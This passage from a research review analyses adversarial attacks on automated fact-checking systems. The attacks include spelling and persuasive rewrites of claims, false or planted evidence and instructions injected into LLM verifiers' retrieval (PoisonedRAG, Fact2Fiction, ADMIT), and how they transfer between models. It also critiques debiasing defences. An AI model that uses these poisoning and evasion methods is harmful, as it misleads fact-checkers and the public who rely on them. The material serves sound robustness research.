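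InFact, which won a 2024 fact-checking competition, first splits a claim into sub-questions, then searches for evidence on each and combines the answers into a verdict, according to *FACT2FICTION* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026). HiSS divides a claim into sub-claims and works through a series of questions and answers for each. A misleading passage at first affects only the sub-question it helps to answer, much as an altered sentence enters a single node of a graph. Its effect can spread when the system combines the answers.

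DEFAME searches in rounds, and after each one the model uses what it has found to choose what to look for next. A misleading passage can therefore distort later searches as well as the verdict, but a later search can also find a correction.

The earlier experiments tested the altered claims of 2019 to 2022, the camouflaged sentences and the planted evidence only on smaller verifiers, most of which judged a short list of retrieved sentences. None of the experiments included a language model that splits claims or directs its own searches.

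### Altered claims with fixed evidence

In *FACTEVAL*, Mamta and Cocarascu (2025) made 16 kinds of small change to FEVER claims and left the evidence unchanged. They tested BERT and three large language models: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. The changes include synonyms, jumbled words, swapped letters, homoglyphs and LEET, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits or symbols, as in "5candal is a M3xican band". They chose the words to change at random, without using a model, so the test has no surrogate model.

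The table gives accuracy in percent. BERT was fine-tuned on FEVER, while the language models were given only instructions. The percentages in the first column show how heavily the claims were altered.

| Change to the claim | BERT | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.01 | 57.43 | 72.73 | 77.44 |
| Contractions | 81.36 | 47.55 | 70.32 | 75.74 |
| Swapped letters | 71.94 | 39.05 | 65.68 | 70.42 |
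| Jumbled words | 73.15 | 35.71 | 60.33 | 65.04 |
| Homoglyphs, 50% | 70.87 | 47.53 | 62.58 | 66.66 |
| LEET, 50% | 48.65 | 37.45 | 46.58 | 50.89 |

Heavy LEET spelling lowered BERT's accuracy by 45.4 points and Mistral's by 26.2, or 58% as much. Mistral's smaller drop doesn't show that it handles LEET better, because BERT started much higher and both models ended below 50%, on a task where guessing would score 33%. With a few labelled examples added to its prompt, Mistral's accuracy on ordinary claims rose to 83.82%, and LEET then lowered it by 40.8 points, or 90% of BERT's drop.

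The baseline is also doubtful. Changing "did not" to "didn't" lowered BERT's score by 12.7 points, and the reverse change lowered it by 12.2. Few claims can contain both forms, and most probably contain neither, so either each test covered only the claims that the edit could change, which may be harder than average, or something other than the edits lowered the scores. Relative to the contraction scores, heavy homoglyphs lowered BERT's score by 10.5 points, Gemma's by 9.1 and Mistral's by 7.7. Mamta and Cocarascu conclude that Mistral and Gemma are more resilient than BERT, but on this measure their advantage under homoglyphs nearly disappears.

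Some of the altered claims also have the wrong label. In one example of letter swapping, "1997 was the year No Way Out was released" became a claim about 1979. Llama and Gemma correctly switched from Supported to Refuted, but the benchmark counts their new answers as errors.

The results therefore show that noisy spelling harms both BERT and language models, but not how much the harm differs between them. Mamta and Cocarascu compare the models' overall scores rather than their errors on the same claims, so the results include no transfer rate. They also tried to make the models more robust. Retraining BERT on altered claims cut the share of its accuracy lost to heavy LEET from 48% to 17%. Adding altered examples to Mistral's prompt cut its loss only from 49% to 39%, and made several other alterations to the claims more harmful.

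Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, used a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to rewrite each claim with persuasion techniques such as slogans, appeals to popularity and vague wording. These changes are harder to filter out than odd spelling. For example, the model replaced 50 days with "approximately one and a half months" in a false claim about how long a bird's eggs take to hatch. The rewritten claim is still false, because the evidence gives about 30 days.

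The targets were RoBERTa, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, all fine-tuned to answer only true or false. Qwen generated the rewrites without feedback from any of them, so again there was no surrogate, but all three verifiers were tested on the same rewrites. The table gives their accuracy in percent with the annotated evidence. FEVEROUS is a later dataset with longer claims, and its evidence includes tables and lists.

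| Dataset and claims | RoBERTa | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER, original | 94.3 | 90.3 | 91.4 |
| FEVER, plain paraphrase | 91.2 | 86.7 | 87.6 |
| FEVER, all persuasive rewrites | 76.4 | 76.1 | 76.0 |
| FEVER, worst rewrite for each target | 16.4 | 12.7 | 15.0 |
| FEVEROUS, original | 89.4 | 85.0 | 88.6 |
| FEVEROUS, plain paraphrase | 88.2 | 83.8 | 88.1 |
| FEVEROUS, all persuasive rewrites | 72.6 | 76.5 | 76.5 |
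| FEVEROUS, worst rewrite for each target | 25.0 | 35.4 | 21.6 |

Averaged over all the rewrites, RoBERTa lost 17.9 points on FEVER, Llama 14.2 and Mistral 15.4. The drops for Llama and Mistral were thus 79% and 86% as large as RoBERTa's, but on FEVEROUS they were only 51% and 72% as large. Plain paraphrases lowered each model's score by less than 4 points, so rewording alone explains little of the damage. Fine-tuning doesn't explain it either, since a Llama model given instructions but not trained on FEVER still lost 12.2 points.

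The much lower scores in the "worst rewrite" rows don't measure transfer, because the attacker tries 15 rewrites of each claim on each target model and keeps the one that damages that model most. A transfer test would instead choose the worst rewrite for RoBERTa and then give that same text to Llama.

Choosing the worst rewrite of each claim also favours defective ones. An annotator checked 690 rewrites against the evidence, and Leite and colleagues dropped eight techniques that too often changed or obscured the correct verdict. Of the remaining rewrites, 90.2% kept their label, 1.6% reversed it and 8.2% became impossible to judge from the evidence. If these defects occurred independently, about 79% of claims would have at least one among their 15 rewrites, and an attacker looking for the worst rewrite might often pick a defective one.

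Even the averages are hard to interpret, because the verifiers could not answer NotEnoughInfo. A verifier that found a vaguely worded claim unsupported had to label it false. When RoBERTa was given evidence, the FEVER rewrites made it reject 39.2% of the true claims it had previously accepted, but accept only 7.0% of the false claims it had previously rejected. Most of these errors would not help someone spreading false claims. The main exception was vague wording, which made RoBERTa accept 38% of the false claims it had previously rejected.

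### Altered claims when the system searches

Rewording a claim can also make the right evidence harder to retrieve. Leite and colleagues tested a retriever that matches keywords and Contriever, which compares vectors. On FEVER, persuasive rewrites lowered the share of correct evidence among the top five results by 17.4 points with keyword matching and 8.0 points with Contriever. The persuasion techniques ranked in much the same order of harm with both retrievers. Vague wording did the most harm because it removed the names and numbers that identify the right page. Contriever still found more of the evidence, so a weakness in one retriever carried over only partly to the other.

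*DECEIVE-AFC* tests this kind of attack on complete systems, using a surrogate verifier that can search for evidence. GPT-4o rewrites a claim and the surrogate checks it, repeating this up to ten times. Some rewrites try to mislead the search by using rare synonyms or replacing names with indirect descriptions. Others add irrelevant facts, complicate the grammar, or turn a simple claim into one that takes several steps to check. The experiment used 1,642 real-world claims, about half of them true.

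The finished claims were then given unchanged to HiSS, DEFAME and LEMMA. LEMMA writes several search queries and gives the results to its language model. The table compares the resulting drop in performance with the drop caused by four kinds of spelling noise from Mamta and Cocarascu. All figures are percentages except the points lost.

| System | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Points lost | Retained drop | Points lost to the worst spelling noise |
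|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-search-preview (surrogate) | 90.5 | 57.4 | 33.1 | – | – |
| HiSS | 77.5 | 61.9 | 15.6 | 47 | 8.4 |
| LEMMA | 66.1 | 51.1 | 15.0 | 45 | 10.9 |
| DEFAME | 78.7 | 53.7 | 25.0 | 76 | 8.1 |

The attack clearly affected systems that were not used to craft it. It worked on HiSS even though HiSS splits the claim, and DEFAME had the largest loss despite searching repeatedly. LEMMA's smaller loss does not show robustness, because 51.1% is close to what guessing would achieve.

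The last column is a rough control, since the spelling changes needed no surrogate. The crafted claims did 16.9 points more damage than the worst spelling noise on DEFAME, but only 7.2 more on HiSS and 4.1 more on LEMMA. A closer control would have GPT-4o rewrite the claims without feedback from the surrogate, to separate the effect of that feedback from the general difficulty of GPT-4o's prose.

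*DECEIVE-AFC* also reports a success rate of 36.6% on the surrogate, 19.5% on HiSS, 18.8% on LEMMA and 31.4% on DEFAME. This is the share of altered claims that pass the validity check and produce a wrong verdict. It is not a transfer rate, because it can include claims that didn't fool the surrogate. The paper doesn't report how many claims fooled both the surrogate and each of the other systems, which is needed to calculate a transfer rate.

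The validity check is stricter during the search than at the end. While refining a claim, the attacker accepts only versions that a similarity model scores at 0.85 or higher and that both imply the original and follow from it. The final evaluation lowers the threshold to 0.7 and rules out only contradictions, but people check the claims that meet only this looser standard. This human check matters because similarity filters missed most invalid rewrites in *AtomEval*. Turning off the validity check during refinement raised the share of changed verdicts slightly, from 42.1% to 43.3%, but reduced valid successes from 36.6% to 23.1%, so nearly half of the changed verdicts came from invalid rewrites.

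Some of the transfer may come from the search rather than the verifier. The surrogate is accurate partly because it often finds fact-checking articles that contain the original claim and its verdict. Rewording a claim can make such an article harder to find, even if the model would have interpreted the new wording correctly. The three targets also search the web, so they may depend on the same articles. Testing each system on the reworded claim with the evidence it had found for the original would show how much the rewording still harms the verdict when the search is unaffected.

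### Planted evidence under different designs

He and colleagues compared how planted evidence affects DEFAME, InFact and a simple system that searches once using the whole claim and reads the results in one prompt. All three ran on GPT-4o-mini. Each system was tested only on real-world claims from the AVeriTeC dataset that it had classified correctly, which left between 265 and 274 claims per system. An attack counted as successful only if it changed the verdict from Supported to Refuted or the reverse.

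One attack that He and colleagues tested, PoisonedRAG, uses no information from the target. It uses a language model to write false evidence about the whole claim and attaches the claim itself so that the retriever finds the evidence. Their own attack, Fact2Fiction, generates sub-questions like those a claim-splitting system might generate and writes false evidence for each. It also uses the target's explanation of its original verdict to decide what to contradict and where to concentrate the planted text. They therefore reran Fact2Fiction for each target, so its success on several systems shows that the method can be repeated, not that a finished attack transfers.

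The table gives success rates in percent. Planting text equal to 1% of the available evidence means adding about eight passages per claim, and 8% means adding about 66.

| System | PoisonedRAG, 1% | PoisonedRAG, 8% | Fact2Fiction, 1% | Fact2Fiction, 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 42.4 | 57.4 | 43.4 | 65.7 |
| DEFAME, repeated search | 33.5 | 42.4 | 42.4 | 63.6 |
| InFact, sub-questions | 35.8 | 45.3 | 46.0 | 59.9 |

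PoisonedRAG gives the fairer comparison of designs because the attack doesn't adapt to them. At the 8% level, its success rate was 15 percentage points lower on DEFAME and 12 points lower on InFact than on the simple system. Retrieval explains part of the difference for InFact, where 63.2% of the retrieved passages were planted, compared with 88.1% in the simple system. The share was nearly as high for DEFAME, at 83.9%, so the attack probably succeeded less often there mainly because of how DEFAME used the passages it retrieved. He et al. suggest that answers to other sub-claims expose the false one.

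This protection isn't reliable. He and colleagues also tried false evidence without the attached claim. At the 1% level, this attack succeeded on 31.8% of claims with InFact and 25.7% with the simple system, even though planted text made up only 20.5% of the evidence InFact retrieved, compared with 52.2% for the simple system. One false answer to an important sub-question may be enough to change InFact's verdict. Splitting a claim makes generic text harder to retrieve, but it can also let a single passage settle a decisive part of the claim.

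The explanations that these systems publish also help the attacker. When He and colleagues spread the planted text evenly across sub-questions instead of using the explanation to find the most important ones, success on InFact at the 1% level fell from 46.0% to 33.6%, below PoisonedRAG's 35.8%. With more planted text, the benefit of using the explanation shrank to about 3 points, since the attacker could cover every sub-question anyway. An attacker who can't query the target may therefore lose much of this method's advantage with only a few planted passages.

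*ADMIT* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a transfer test. Its attacker never consults the target. It gathers passages like those the target would probably find, adds a false one and gives them all to a surrogate verifier. If the surrogate keeps the correct verdict, a language model revises the false passage and the attacker tries again. The attacker then adds the final version to the target's evidence collection. However, it does this even when no version succeeds, so the success rate includes passages that never fooled the surrogate. In a separate FEVER test of the attack's resource use, 65% of claims had a successful passage within five rounds.

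The next table gives success rates in percent on FEVER when the target reads ten passages in one prompt. Each cell shows the rate with one planted passage, then with five. The first attack plants an instruction telling the target which verdict to give, rather than planting false evidence.

| Attack | Llama-3.3-70B | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction | 39 / 14 | 6 / 6 | 14 / 8 |
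| PoisonedRAG | 37 / 45 | 19 / 49 | 38 / 48 |
| ADMIT | 58 / 73 | 44 / 63 | 50 / 59 |

The success of planted instructions depended heavily on the model, but plausible false evidence worked on all three. ADMIT also did better than PoisonedRAG on each model, by 11 to 28 points in every cell. With only 100 claims per dataset, the 95% interval around each figure is about ten points either way, so the smaller gains could be partly due to chance. GPT-4o both wrote the passages and served as a target, so the results for the other two models are better evidence of transfer.

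The paper's headline success rate of 86% is less informative. It is close to the results for a setting in which the attacker plants five passages and the target reads only five. The retriever nearly always returned the planted text, so the model probably received no true evidence. When the target read ten passages, five of them true, success averaged 80% on open models, 67% on models trained to reason at length and 65% on commercial ones. These averages don't support Wu and colleagues' claim that reasoning models are the most vulnerable.

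They also tested other ways of handling the evidence. When the system judged each passage separately and took a majority vote, the attack often succeeded more, especially on scientific claims. Grouping similar passages and weighing the groups against each other worked better but didn't stop the attack. Against agents that alternated between reasoning and searching, the attack succeeded 37% to 65% of the time with few planted passages and 88% to 94% of the time with many. These agents rephrase their own queries, so planted text can evidently still work when the search is worded differently. As with KGAT, being able to compare conflicting passages did not ensure that the system detected a conflict or withheld its verdict.

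ADMIT also transferred between retrievers, though not equally well. Wu and colleagues added likely search queries to the planted text to help retrievers find it. On average, Contriever returned 86% of the planted passages, a version of Contriever trained further on search data returned 98%, and BGE-large returned 96%. On health claims, the original Contriever returned only about half.

### The attacker's model and the target's model

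In the main comparison by He and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini both wrote the false evidence and ran the fact-checking systems. The attack might have worked well because the same model did both. The appendices to an earlier version of the paper, *Fact2Fiction* (2025), report results with one model changed at a time, so this explanation can be checked. The table gives success rates against DEFAME in percent.

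| Model that writes the evidence | Model that runs DEFAME | 1% planted | 8% planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | 42.4 | 63.6 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | GPT-4o-mini | 41.6 | 61.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o-mini | 50.9 | 70.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Gemini-2.0-Flash | 24.4 | 46.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V3 | 25.5 | 46.6 |

Changing the model that wrote the planted passages did little harm to the attack, and DeepSeek-V3 even improved it. Changing the target model reduced success by about 40% at the lower level and 27% at the higher one. Using the same model on both sides therefore gave no visible advantage, and GPT-4o-mini was easier to fool. The attack works on all three models, but a loss of 17 or 18 points is substantial for an attack that He and colleagues describe as independent of the language model. At the 8% level, between 87.5% and 95.1% of the retrieved passages were planted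 whichever model ran DEFAME, so most of the difference must come from how the models used them.

Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern. Passages written by GPT-4o reversed 61% of GPT-4o's verdicts, 74% of Llama-3.3-70B's and 81% of GPT-3.5-turbo's. Passages written by Qwen2.5-32B reversed 62%, 63% and 86%, respectively. GPT-4o was the hardest of the three to fool with either set of passages, and its own passages fooled it no more often than Qwen's did.

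The evidence the attacker practises on can matter as much as the model. On health claims, attacks succeeded 59% of the time after practice on passages from a web search, and 42% after practice on passages a language model had made up from memory. On FEVER, the made-up passages worked better, with 74% against 63%. A language model probably knows enough about the famous people and films in FEVER to imitate the evidence, but not enough about specialised medical claims.

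It is unclear whether a shared model helped the altered claims in *DECEIVE-AFC* transfer, because the paper doesn't state which language models ran HiSS, LEMMA and DEFAME. One or more of them may have used a model closely related to the GPT-4o-based surrogate. All the models named in these five studies are older than the leading models of late 2026. GPT-4o resisted planted evidence better than GPT-3.5-turbo did, but planting one passage in ten still reversed 44% of its verdicts on FEVER. These rates can't be assumed to hold for newer models unless the same altered text is tested on them.

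## Why perturbations transfer and when they do not

The transfer seen in these experiments has five possible explanations. The surrogate and target may use similar encoders and vocabularies, so that one edit corrupts the input to both. They may have learned the same shortcuts from FEVER. They may depend on the same retriever and so lose the same evidence. The edit may have removed information that any verifier would need. Or the target may base its verdict on one sentence even though it reads five, which would make it behave much like a single-sentence surrogate. More than one of these explanations can be true, but they predict different results when a researcher changes the encoder, the training data, the retriever or the evidence.

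### Sensitivity, alignment and variability

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, offer a general theory. It concerns the loss ℓ, a number that grows as a model's output gets further from the correct answer. Suppose an attacker adds a small change δ to the input x. If the loss is roughly a straight line near x, the target's new loss is

ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + δᵀ∇ℓ(x)

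The gradient ∇ℓ records how fast the loss rises in each direction. An attacker who can't see the target's gradient uses the surrogate's, written ∇ℓ̂, and makes a change of length ε in that direction:

δ = ε ∇ℓ̂ / ‖∇ℓ̂‖

Combining the two formulas gives

increase in the target's loss ≈ ε × S × R

S = ‖∇ℓ‖

R = (∇ℓ̂ · ∇ℓ) / (‖∇ℓ̂‖ ‖∇ℓ‖)

S is the target's sensitivity to changes in its input. R measures the alignment of the two models as the cosine of the angle between their gradients. It equals 1 if the models are most vulnerable in the same direction and 0 if those directions are at right angles.

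For example, suppose the surrogate's gradient is (3, 4) and ε is 1, so the attacker's change is (0.6, 0.8). If the target's gradient is (4, 3), its loss rises by 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8, close to the 5 that an attacker with full access could cause. If the target's gradient is (0.4, 0.3), the alignment is the same but the loss rises by only 0.48. If the target's gradient is (4, −3), the transferred attack has no effect, although a direct attack would still raise the loss by 5.

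A third quantity, the variability of the surrogate's loss, measures how much the loss at a given point changes when the surrogate is retrained on different data from the same source:

V = E[ℓ̂²] − E[ℓ̂]²

E is the average over training sets. If V is high, the attacker may find a weakness that exists in only one copy of the surrogate.

Demontis and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits and on Android malware. Gradient alignment predicted how well attacks transferred. Simpler, more strongly regularised surrogates usually worked better than complex ones of the same type, even with a fifth of the training data.

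In Thorne's experiment, rules learned from the old Decomposable Attention network lowered scores more than rules learned from BERT. Differences in sensitivity and variability may not explain this, because these measures can only be compared between models trained with the same learning algorithm, and the Decomposable Attention rules also produced more incorrect claims.

### From continuous changes to words

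Atanasova and colleagues found trigger words using an estimate that is the direct counterpart of this formula for text. The estimate is less reliable for words than for pixels, because replacing a word is a large jump and the loss may not change linearly over that distance.

Alignment is also harder to measure. BERT and RoBERTa split words differently and assign different vectors to the pieces, so their gradients cannot be compared directly. A practical substitute would be to list possible edits, measure how much each one raises each model's loss, and correlate the two sets of results. A high correlation would mean that an edit chosen on one model is likely to harm the other.

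The malware experiment is the closer of the two to text editing. Its inputs were lists of features that an app either has or lacks, and the attacker could add up to 30 features but not remove any. The main findings still held. Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, were easy to fool on digits but much more robust on malware, because a few added features rarely affected all the trees. Text is different because changing one word can alter the meaning of the words around it, whereas adding a feature doesn't change the others.

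Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, studied word replacements directly, using 63 models that classified news by topic or film reviews by sentiment. As a baseline, they trained two copies of a model from different random starting points, attacked one and tested the same attack on the other. They then measured how much transfer changed from this baseline when the attacked model differed from the tested model in one respect.

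The average gap on news with PWWS, a synonym attack, was 28.6 percentage points for a different tokenisation (how the model splits text into units), 19.7 for a different architecture, 8.5 for different word vectors and 6.6 for a different number of layers. The order was the same on film reviews and with a second attack based on a genetic algorithm. But the second attack's gaps on news were only 3.0, 1.8, 1.5 and 1.3 points, so the importance of tokenisation depends heavily on the attack.

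The next table gives some transfer rates for PWWS on news, in percent. The BERT group also includes RoBERTa and ALBERT. LSTMs process text in order, while CNNs detect patterns in short stretches of it.

| Surrogate | Target: LSTM | Target: CNN | Target: BERT group |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 44.8 | 35.3 | 19.0 |
| CNN | 34.3 | 44.2 | 16.9 |
| BERT group | 35.7 | 34.8 | 39.6 |

Attacks crafted against LSTMs transferred poorly to the BERT group, but attacks crafted within that group transferred about twice as well. Yuan and colleagues suggest that pretrained models spread their attention over more words, which makes replacing a few words less effective. Tokenisation and pretraining changed together in this comparison, so either could explain the difference.

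These rates don't apply directly to fact verification. One set of replacements that fooled all 63 models turned "President Bush" into "Chairman Bush". That change leaves the topic of a news story unchanged, but it could make a claim false or an evidence sentence useless.

### Encoders and vocabularies

If shared encoders cause transfer, an attack should weaken when the target uses a different encoder, especially if it exploits how the original encoder splits words. How the target combines evidence should matter little.

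Abdelnabi and Fritz's invisible-character attacks fit this prediction. Homoglyphs did much less damage when KGAT used RoBERTa-large instead of BERT-base, but CorefBERT, which is BERT with further training, gave almost no protection.

Repairing the altered sentence could further test whether tokenisation causes the damage. Abdelnabi and Fritz suggest that optical character recognition, which reads text from an image, might recover the original sentence. If tokenisation is the cause, the repaired sentence should restore the original verdict with any verifier. The repair would not help a sentence that has lost its deciding fact.

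The synonym attack fits less well. Its surrogate was RoBERTa-base, yet KGAT lost slightly less accuracy with RoBERTa-large than with BERT-base.

However, under the formula for transfer, the difference in model size could hide a benefit from the matching encoder family. Suppose the matching family raised alignment by 25% but the larger model was 30% less sensitive to changes. The product would be 1.25 × 0.70 = 0.875, close to the observed retained drop of 89%. The 25% and 30% are invented, and lost accuracy isn't the same as increased loss, but the example shows why an accuracy comparison can't rule out an effect of the encoder.

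### Shortcuts learned from the claims

Verifiers with different designs may also fail on the same inputs because they learned the same misleading patterns. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, trained BERT on FEVER claims without any evidence. The model reached 61.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for always choosing one label.

To find the phrases behind this result, they scored each phrase w and label l as follows:

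LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) log(p(l | w) / p(l))

Local mutual information (LMI) is high for phrases that are both common and strongly associated with a label. The phrase with the highest LMI for Refuted was "did not". 83% of its occurrences in the training claims were in refuted claims, probably because annotators often negated a true claim to make a false one.

A model that has learned to associate negation with Refuted should tend to give that verdict when an attacker adds a negation, even if the new claim is true. If all FEVER-trained verifiers learned this association, they should make the same mistake. But under the rule-based attacks on claims, Transformer mostly answered NotEnoughInfo on the altered claims, while Enhanced ESIM mostly answered Supported. Negation shortcuts may have contributed to some errors, but they can't explain most of these verdicts.

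Shortcuts that rely on the claim alone should reduce the damage from altered evidence, because a model that ignores the evidence can't be fooled by changing it. Such shortcuts may partly explain why KGAT still reached the expected verdict on 42% of supported claims without their annotated evidence.

Adversarial triggers can transfer between models trained on different datasets. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) crafted trigger phrases against an LSTM trained on one set of film reviews. The triggers lowered accuracy by 14% to 51% on a BERT model trained on the same dataset, and by 18% to 34% on an LSTM trained on a different set of film reviews. The two datasets may contain similar patterns, or the triggers may exploit something common to sentiment models.

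### Testing the explanation by removing shortcuts

If shared shortcuts cause transfer, removing them should reduce it. To measure how much models rely on these shortcuts, Schuster and colleagues built the Symmetric FEVER test set. One original pair combines the false claim that Telemundo is an English-language network with evidence calling it a Spanish-language one. They wrote a second pair with the languages exchanged, so its evidence also refutes its claim. Swapping the evidence between the two pairs then gives two supported pairs. Every claim appears once with each label, so a model can't predict the label from the claim alone.

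A model that ignores the evidence can be right on at most two of the four pairs, so if it is right on the original pair, it can be right on only one of the three new ones, or 33.3%. Schuster and colleagues chose original pairs that NSMN got right. NSMN scored 58.7% on the new pairs, so it must have used the evidence in many cases, but this was still far below the 81.8% it scored on ordinary supported and refuted claims.

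Their defence, reweighting, gives more weight in training to claims that break a pattern. For each phrase j and label c, it computes

b(j, c) = Σ(1 + αᵢ) over claims with phrase j and label c / Σ(1 + αᵢ) over all claims with phrase j

The method chooses extra weights αᵢ for the claims to keep b, a label's weighted share of the claims containing a phrase, from getting too high for any label, with a penalty for large weights. For "did not", this cut the weighted share of Refuted from 83% to 35%. In a simplified case with 100 claims containing "did not", 83 of them refuted, the other 17 would each need about nine times the weight of a refuted claim to get the same result.

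Reweighting raised BERT's accuracy on the new Symmetric pairs from 58.3% to 61.6% but lowered it on ordinary claims from 86.2% to 84.6%. The gain confirms that phrase patterns contributed to BERT's errors, but its small size suggests either that reweighting left many shortcuts in place or that most of the errors had another cause. The result doesn't measure transfer, because Symmetric FEVER is not an attack crafted on a surrogate.

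Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Debiasing for Fact Verification*, tested several defences on both the Symmetric pairs and 766 adversarial claims that they attribute to Thorne and colleagues. Their own method, CLEVER, trains one model on claims with evidence and another on claims alone. It then subtracts the second model's output from the first:

O(final) = O(claim and evidence) − O(claim only)

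In one CLEVER example, the claim and evidence each list states that allowed electrocution in 2014, but one list includes Idaho where the other has Virginia. The model given both the claim and the evidence assigns Supported a probability of 0.89 and Refuted 0.11, while the claim-only model assigns 0.98 and 0.02. Subtracting the second pair from the first leaves −0.09 for Supported and +0.09 for Refuted, so CLEVER correctly answers Refuted. It counts the evidence toward Refuted because adding the evidence lowers the probability of Supported.

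The table gives accuracy in percent. CrossAug adds training examples with altered claims and evidence, and PoE gives less weight to examples that a claim-only model classifies easily.

| Method | Symmetric pairs | Adversarial claims |
|---|---|---|
| BERT without a defence | 72.08 | 61.93 |
| CrossAug | 78.88 | 61.72 |
| Reweighting | 73.39 | 64.52 |
| PoE | 76.43 | 67.21 |
| CLEVER | 84.73 | 68.34 |

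CLEVER improved accuracy on the adversarial claims by 6.4 percentage points. Xu and colleagues describe this as an improvement of about 10%, which is relative to BERT's score. Their BERT baseline also differs from that of Schuster and colleagues, which scored 58.3% on the Symmetric pairs. Xu and colleagues trained without NotEnoughInfo claims, which may account for some of the difference.

The results only partly support the shortcut explanation. CrossAug gained 6.8 points on the Symmetric pairs and nothing on the adversarial claims, while reweighting gained more on the adversarial claims than on the Symmetric pairs. If one set of shortcuts caused both kinds of error, gains on the two sets should have risen together. Xu and colleagues also don't report accuracy on the unaltered versions of the adversarial claims, so it is unclear how much of CLEVER's gain comes from greater resistance to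 the alterations.

### Shortcuts in graph-based verifiers

Xu and colleagues also applied CLEVER to KGAT and report better accuracy on both sets. Zhang, Zhang and Zhou (2024) made a broader comparison in *Causal Walk*, testing several ways of combining evidence, all with the same encoder, BERT-base. They trained all models on FEVER without NotEnoughInfo claims.

Their own verifier, Causal Walk, represents the claim and evidence sentences as nodes and looks for a path through them that leads to a verdict. Starting at the claim, the probability of a path r is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

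P(r) = Π P(node k → node k+1)

The verifier keeps the three most probable paths. For each, it predicts a verdict while averaging over typical graphs g from the training data:

P(verdict) = Σ P(r) Σ P(g) P(verdict | r, g), summed over paths r and graphs g

The inner average should keep the verdict from depending on patterns specific to one combination of claim and evidence. This method, called front-door adjustment, removes hidden bias only if the bias doesn't affect the choice of path and the input affects the verdict only through that path. A neural network trained on biased data may not meet those conditions.

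The table gives accuracy in percent. The last column covers altered claims with more than two pieces of evidence.

| Verifier | Ordinary claims | Adversarial claims | Adversarial, several pieces of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Concat | 82.14 | 59.08 | 62.12 |
| GEAR | 86.58 | 57.81 | 63.36 |
| KGAT | 86.74 | 59.34 | 64.85 |
| CLEVER | 78.68 | 59.85 | 64.36 |
| Causal Walk | 90.19 | 62.13 | 67.08 |

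GEAR and KGAT were more than 4 points ahead of BERT-Concat on ordinary claims, but their advantage disappeared on the adversarial ones. The percentages fit a test set of 787 claims. That would put KGAT two claims ahead of BERT-Concat and GEAR ten behind it. At that size, the 95% interval around each score is more than 3 points either way. The graph-based verifiers may have had a small advantage on claims with several pieces of evidence, but KGAT's lead there appears to be about 11 claims out of 404.

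CLEVER's gain over BERT-Concat on the adversarial claims was 0.8 points, compared with 6.4 in the original paper. The two sets of claims may differ, since Xu and colleagues list 766. The models also differ, because Zhang and colleagues used different training settings.

Causal Walk had the highest accuracy in all three columns, but its adjustment for bias explains little of its lead under attack. Removing the adjustment lowered accuracy by 2.33 points on ordinary claims and 1.27 on adversarial ones. If the adjustment worked mainly by removing shortcuts that the attack exploits, it should have helped more on adversarial claims than on ordinary ones.

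Evidence can contain shortcuts too. In PolitiHop, a dataset of political claims that need several pieces of evidence, one sentence about a flagged post appears 85 times in the training set, mostly with refuted claims. Zhang and colleagues built a balanced set by using GPT-4 to write claims and evidence with the opposite labels. The graph-based verifier GEAR had an accuracy of 89.47% on PolitiHop's existing adversarial version and 51.17% on the balanced set, about what guessing between two labels would achieve. Causal Walk reached 57.02% on the balanced set. Machine-written evidence may have made the test harder in other ways, but using a graph doesn't prevent a verifier from learning shortcuts.

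### Why a fixed adversarial set is not enough

Researchers altered the claims in these adversarial sets before CLEVER and Causal Walk existed, so a good score on them shows resistance to those earlier attacks. It does not show that a defended model would resist an attacker who searches for its particular weaknesses.

A defence can reduce the target's alignment with one surrogate without making the target less sensitive. In the example with two-dimensional gradients, changing the target's gradient from (4, 3) to (4, −3) reduces the effect of the old attack from 4.8 to zero, but a new attack in the direction of the target's new gradient still raises its loss by 5.

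CLEVER could be open to an attack of this kind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a true claim gets a probability for Supported of 0.80 with evidence and 0.55 without it. The difference is +0.25, so the verdict is Supported. An attacker then adds a harmless phrase that is common in supported claims, and the two probabilities rise to 0.85 and 0.97. The difference is now −0.12, so the verdict becomes Refuted, even though the model with evidence assigns a higher probability to the right answer than before. Xu and colleagues acknowledge the related weakness that subtraction can remove useful information when a claim contains no obvious bias.

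A proper test would let the attacker use the final output after subtraction and would include attacks transferred from other models. In theory a direct attack is at least as strong as a transferred one, but this holds only while the loss is approximately linear. In experiments on corrupting training data, Demontis and colleagues found that attacks developed on a surrogate sometimes did more damage than direct ones, perhaps because a smoother surrogate made strong attacks easier to find.

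### Shared retrieval and lost information

A common retriever can make two unrelated verifiers look as if they share a weakness. Let m be the share of claims for which both lose the deciding evidence and give the wrong verdict. Suppose that on the rest, the attack fools the surrogate with probability a and the target with probability b, independently. The transfer rate is then

[m + (1 − m)ab] / [m + (1 − m)a]

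Suppose two verifiers share a retriever, and a perturbation makes it miss the necessary evidence 30% of the time, causing both verifiers to fail. When the evidence is retrieved, the perturbation fools each verifier independently 20% of the time. The attack would then succeed against the first verifier in 44% of cases and against both in 32.8%, a transfer rate of 75%. If both verifiers were given the evidence directly, the rate would be 20%. Most of the apparent transfer would therefore come from cases where neither verifier received the evidence.

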